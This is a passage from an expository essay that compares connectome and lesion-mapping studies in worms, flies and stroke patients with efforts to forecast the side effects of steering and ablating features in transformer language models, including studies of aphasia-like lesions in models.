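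They then repeated the stimulations in a simulation based on the wiring diagram. The simulation set each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes that the neurons express. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but across all pairs the predictions had an R² below 0. Many neurons directly connected to the stimulated neuron reliably failed to respond, and some pairs responded strongly although the simulation predicted almost no effect.

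The worm's wiring diagram predicts neurons' responses to stimulation poorly, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses, by releasing peptides that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues stimulated it. In mutant worms that cannot release peptides normally, the responses the team examined most closely shrank or disappeared. But the wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses poorly too, so peptides cannot be the whole explanation. A wiring diagram also leaves the strength and sign of each connection uncertain. When the team fitted both to the measured responses, the predictions improved but were still poor.

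A later linear model from the same laboratory, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, did much better. It allows connections only where the worm has synapses and learns their strengths from the stimulation recordings. In worms left out of the fitting, its predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeat measurements matched each other. Models with scrambled wiring did far worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve the predictions.

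The 92% compares the model with the best that any forecast could do, given how much worms differ, so it is not an R². If the responses of two groups of worms correlated at 0.5, a model that did 92% as well would reach 0.46. The two results are therefore compatible. The wiring restricts where signals can go, but researchers have to stimulate neurons to learn how strong the connections are, much as DBS risk maps need outcomes from earlier patients. A model that is accurate on average can also be wrong about particular connections. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, says in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that signalling outside the synapses may be very important for an individual connection even if it accounts for little overall.

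Early results in the fruit fly were more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons with a single adjustable parameter, the effect of one synapse. Each simulated neuron fired when its input passed a threshold. They activated or silenced neurons in the simulation, mostly to see whether a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube would fire. They then tested 164 predictions in living flies, and 91% were correct.

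That figure makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which most cell types did nothing. Only 14 of the cell types made flies extend the tube, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. The simulation was right 95% of the time. It predicted extension for 11 cell types, was right about 10 of them, and missed four others that also caused it. Outside the screen, its accuracy was 84%. The predictions clearly depended on the wiring, since activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered the motor neuron in every run with the real connections and in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

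The fly simulation probably did better than the first worm simulation because its task was easier. Shiu and colleagues asked mainly whether a cell at the end of a well-defined pathway would fire, whereas Randi and colleagues asked how strongly every neuron would respond to every other. Shiu and colleagues do not expect their simulated firing rates to be accurate. Forecasts of steering also predict the order or direction of side effects better than their size.

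The fly simulation also failed for some of the same reasons. One neuron it got wrong, Usnea, seems to act through peptides. It also handled inhibitory neurons badly, because every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which extends this kind of model to the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, attributes its failures to an electrical synapse missing from the wiring diagram and to the lack of ongoing activity. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that real wiring with random cell properties was enough to predict which contrast a cell prefers, but that predicting its preferred direction of motion also required training the simulated network on a visual task.

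A transformer's weights contain everything these diagrams lack. They give the strength and sign of every connection, no signal travels outside the network, and a developer can compute the model's ordinary activity on any text. The worm results are therefore a reason to distrust forecasts that use a summary of the weights, but not those that use the full weights. Randi and colleagues found that synapse counts alone poorly predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm. A simulation that followed signals along every path did better, and the measured responses did best. Like the synapse counts, a table of direct overlaps between a transformer's components omits indirect paths.

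### Repeating the experiment

A developer can run a model twice on the same text, with and without an intervention, and attribute any difference to the intervention, but a neurologist has no untreated copy of the patient for comparison. Even genetically identical worms responded differently to the same stimulation, and a given neuron's response sometimes changed sign from one trial to the next. Being able to copy a transformer makes forecasting much easier, because the developer can collect as many training examples as the budget allows, without the differences between individuals that add noise to clinical data.

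The effect of steering differs between texts even within one model. A developer who tests a model on 1,000 prompts therefore has a problem similar to that of a neurologist with 1,000 patients, because the prompts have to resemble those that users will write.

### Changes after the intervention

Brains keep changing after an intervention. Surviving tissue can take over some functions in the weeks after a stroke, and the cognitive decline caused by DBS can develop slowly. This may be one reason lesion maps predicted stroke severity on the first day much better than the patients' condition three months later. A neurologist has to forecast both the initial disturbance and how the brain adapts to it.

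A transformer's weights change only when someone trains or edits the model. Its self-repair happens within a single pass through the layers, so a developer can measure it immediately. This makes side effects easier to forecast than in a brain, although a forecast can become out of date once the weights change.

Side effects can also grow as a model generates text, because each token becomes input for later ones. If steering has a 1% chance of changing each token, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no changed tokens, and each changed token can alter everything after it. Forecasts of the effect at a single token position, such as Duan's, do not cover this.

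### Language models with aphasia

If damage to a language model produced the same combinations of symptoms as damage to a brain, a century of research on aphasia might help predict what else a damaged model would lose. Several teams tested for such similarities in 2026.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) studied stroke patients who had named pictures (214 people) or completed sentences (184). They used the proportions of different kinds of error to predict how much damage each patient had in 24 language regions. They then added noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model, gave it the same tests, and used its errors to predict a brain lesion as if it were a patient. They compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar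 to the model's.

These five patients' lesions matched the predicted lesion better than those of five random patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68% of the sentence conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On average, the correlation between predicted and real lesions rose by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. The model also made far fewer errors in the sounds of words than patients do, perhaps because it builds text from whole words and word fragments.

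Even a large improvement would have been little evidence of how the model is organised. The formula that turns errors into lesions was derived from the same patients who supplied the comparison, so it will tend to assign any set of errors, even random ones, a lesion like those of patients who make similar errors. Feeding the formula invented error profiles would show how much of the match depends on the model. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. The formula linked the model's semantic errors to one set of brain regions and its sound errors to another, as in patients, but they note that this division may come from the patient data. Two members of the team have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

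In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared symptoms in models and people directly, without predicting brain lesions. They made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters, each time setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. Another language model checked the outputs for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 human texts, five sixths of them from people with aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but at very different rates.

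| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The loops occur partly because the test made the models always choose the most likely next token. The combinations of symptoms are more informative. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech-language pathologists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. This gap may be partly because several human symptoms hardly ever occur in the models. Still, knowing which symptoms occur together in people would be of little use for predicting a model's other deficits.

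Results from one model might be a better guide to another model. The symptom profiles of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo models had an average cosine of about 0.94. But a few symptoms, such as loops, dominate all the profiles and would make them look alike even if the other symptoms differed. Results from small models also may not apply to large ones. When Roll and colleagues damaged a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters, they found no symptoms.

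*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these types and distinguish them from "scrambles", the garbled output typical of a broken program. They then switched off attention heads until the classifier detected the chosen type in the model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich. This worked in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models, and human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

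Models with a Broca or Wernicke lesion showed the chosen type in only one of 184 answers to other prompts. They still did worse on other tasks. A typical lesioned model got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 before the lesion. A developer who had seen only the first answer could have predicted that the model would do worse elsewhere, but not in what way.

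The paper's results on new prompts are evidence against its conclusion that language models work in a way "functionally analogous" to the brain. Doctors diagnose a type of aphasia from a patient's performance on several tasks, whereas the search only had to find one answer that satisfied the classifier. With hundreds of heads to choose from, it could succeed without finding anything that the model uses specifically for grammar or meaning.

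Language can go wrong in only so many ways, so brains and transformers can make similar errors because of very different faults. Fridriksson and colleagues give an example from their own tests. Patients often fail to name a picture because they cannot retrieve the word or its sounds, even though they are still trying, while the damaged model may fail because its whole process of generating text has collapsed. Both failures count as "no response", but they would lead to different forecasts about what else has gone wrong.

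### Neighbouring tissue and overlapping features

A stroke or an electrode affects whatever lies within a small region. It can therefore impair two abilities that depend on neighbouring areas of tissue, even if no fibres connect those areas. Neurologists can anticipate many of these side effects from an anatomical atlas.

Features in a transformer have no such neighbourhoods, because superposition makes each one overlap slightly with many others. Suppose 32,000 features point in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The typical overlap between two of them is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A push of length 1 along one feature therefore shifts each of the others by only about 0.016, but the root sum of squares of these shifts is about 2.8, which is larger than the push.

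A developer can calculate all of these overlaps exactly, which no surgeon can do for tissue. But most of the shifts are too small to matter, and a developer cannot tell from the overlaps alone which shifts will push a later component past its threshold. On balance, superposition probably makes forecasting harder, because a developer cannot narrow the search to a few neighbours.

Each attention head has a definite place in a model, but different functions may still share the same heads. In the language-impairment study, when the Broca and Wernicke lesions were compared within the same model and task, typically 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one, about three times as many as expected by chance. If removing a head made the text look more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the text look more like Wernicke's too, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Both resemblance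 scores may mostly reflect how badly the lesion damages the model's language.

### Activation is not the reverse of removal

Even in simple circuits, the effect of removing a component does not reliably predict the effect of activating it. If either of two neurons can trigger a response, activating one produces it, but silencing one has no effect. If the response requires both neurons, silencing either abolishes it, but activating only one does nothing.

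In flies, researchers can test both whether activating a neuron triggers a behavior and whether the behavior requires that neuron, and the results differ. In earlier experiments that Shiu and colleagues used to check their simulation, activating any of ten types of sugar-responsive neuron made flies extend the feeding tube, but only five of the ten were necessary for the response to sugar. In the simulation, 47 sugar-responsive neurons could trigger the motor neuron, but only 14 of them were also needed.

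Electrical stimulation through the same electrode may act like a lesion or have the opposite effect, depending on the pulse rate. To predict from a lesion map whether stimulating a site will cause or relieve a symptom, an investigator must therefore also know how the pulses act there.

Steering has a more predictable immediate effect because the developer chooses the exact vector to add. Ablating a feature removes only as much of it as is present in a given text, so it does nothing if the feature is inactive. Steering can activate the feature in any text, and at levels the model would never reach by itself, so it is not the reverse of ablation.

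The language-impairment study tried to repair its lesions by removing the matching aphasia direction from the model's activations after every layer. In 53 of 54 cases, the output no longer counted as the targeted kind of aphasia, but 52 of those 53 outputs were scrambled rather than normal speech. Removing a random direction instead eliminated the targeted aphasia in 50 or 51 cases. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken the 53 cases for evidence that they had found and reversed the cause of the deficit.

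Steering worked better than lesions on new prompts. When the researchers added an aphasia direction to an undamaged model, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 after lesions in the same models. Side effects measured after ablation may therefore poorly predict those of steering, even when both interventions produce the same behaviour on the prompt used to design them.

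### Hubs among features

The critique of lesion network mapping carries over to transformers because it depends on arithmetic, not biology. Suppose researchers build a matrix showing how often each pair of features is active together. They find 20 features that make a model more sycophantic when steered, and add up the rows for those features to look for a common network. Features that are active alongside almost everything will have the highest totals, whatever the 20 features have in common.

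In the example below, each entry in the matrix is the share of a steered feature's active tokens on which another feature is also active. One general feature is active on half of all tokens and has no connection with sycophancy. A second feature is active on 1% of all tokens, but five of the 20 steered features each share 80% of their active tokens with it. A third is active on 1% of all tokens and is unrelated to any of the steered features.

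| Feature | Sum for the 20 steered features | Average sum for 20 random features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Linked to five of the 20 | 4.15 | 0.2 | 3.95 |
| Unrelated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The general feature has by far the highest sum, and it would also come first if the researchers had studied flattery, dishonesty or a love of owls. Comparing the sums with those for random features removes the general feature and reveals the one with a real link. Using correlations instead of raw counts would also remove this hub, because its activity is unrelated to that of the other features, but it would not remove a feature that truly varies with many others, such as one for formal writing.

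The control therefore repeats the sum for thousands of random feature sets matched to the originals in layer, firing frequency and activation strength. A feature belongs on the map only if its sum is clearly higher than in the random sets. Researchers can then shuffle which side effect is recorded for each intervention. If the map for sycophancy looks the same after shuffling, it describes what steering does in general and nothing specific to sycophancy.

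Some transformer studies have used parts of this control. Wang compared a group of attention heads with random groups of the same size, and the language-impairment study compared its aphasia directions with random ones. Ameisen and colleagues divide each co-activation score by the average activity of the affected feature, which removes the advantage a feature gets just from being active often. These controls apply to a single intervention or link. A map that combines many interventions also needs random sets of interventions, because the hubs become more dominant as the rows add up.

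The language-impairment study also shows how subtracting a shared pattern can help. The directions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had a typical cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and task, so they mostly represented aphasia in general. With the general direction removed, the rest of the Wernicke direction still made the classifier detect Wernicke's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and task.

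Hubs may not be the features with the widest effects. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the number of connections each worm neuron has in the wiring diagram with the number it has in Randi's map of measured responses, and found a correlation of only 0.22. The measured network had 16 hubs that were densely linked to one another, and only two were also hubs in the wiring diagram. Similarly, in transformers, the number of features active alongside a given feature barely predicted how many others would change when Duan steered it.

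A neuron or feature can also look like a hub because of how the data were collected. In the worms, a neuron's number of measured connections correlated at 0.71 with how often the researchers had observed it. Dvali and colleagues found that this did not fully explain which neurons were hubs, but the same bias could easily affect transformer features. Researchers have more chances to detect a feature's links if it is active in thousands of passages, so a rare feature may appear isolated only because few texts in the sample activate it.
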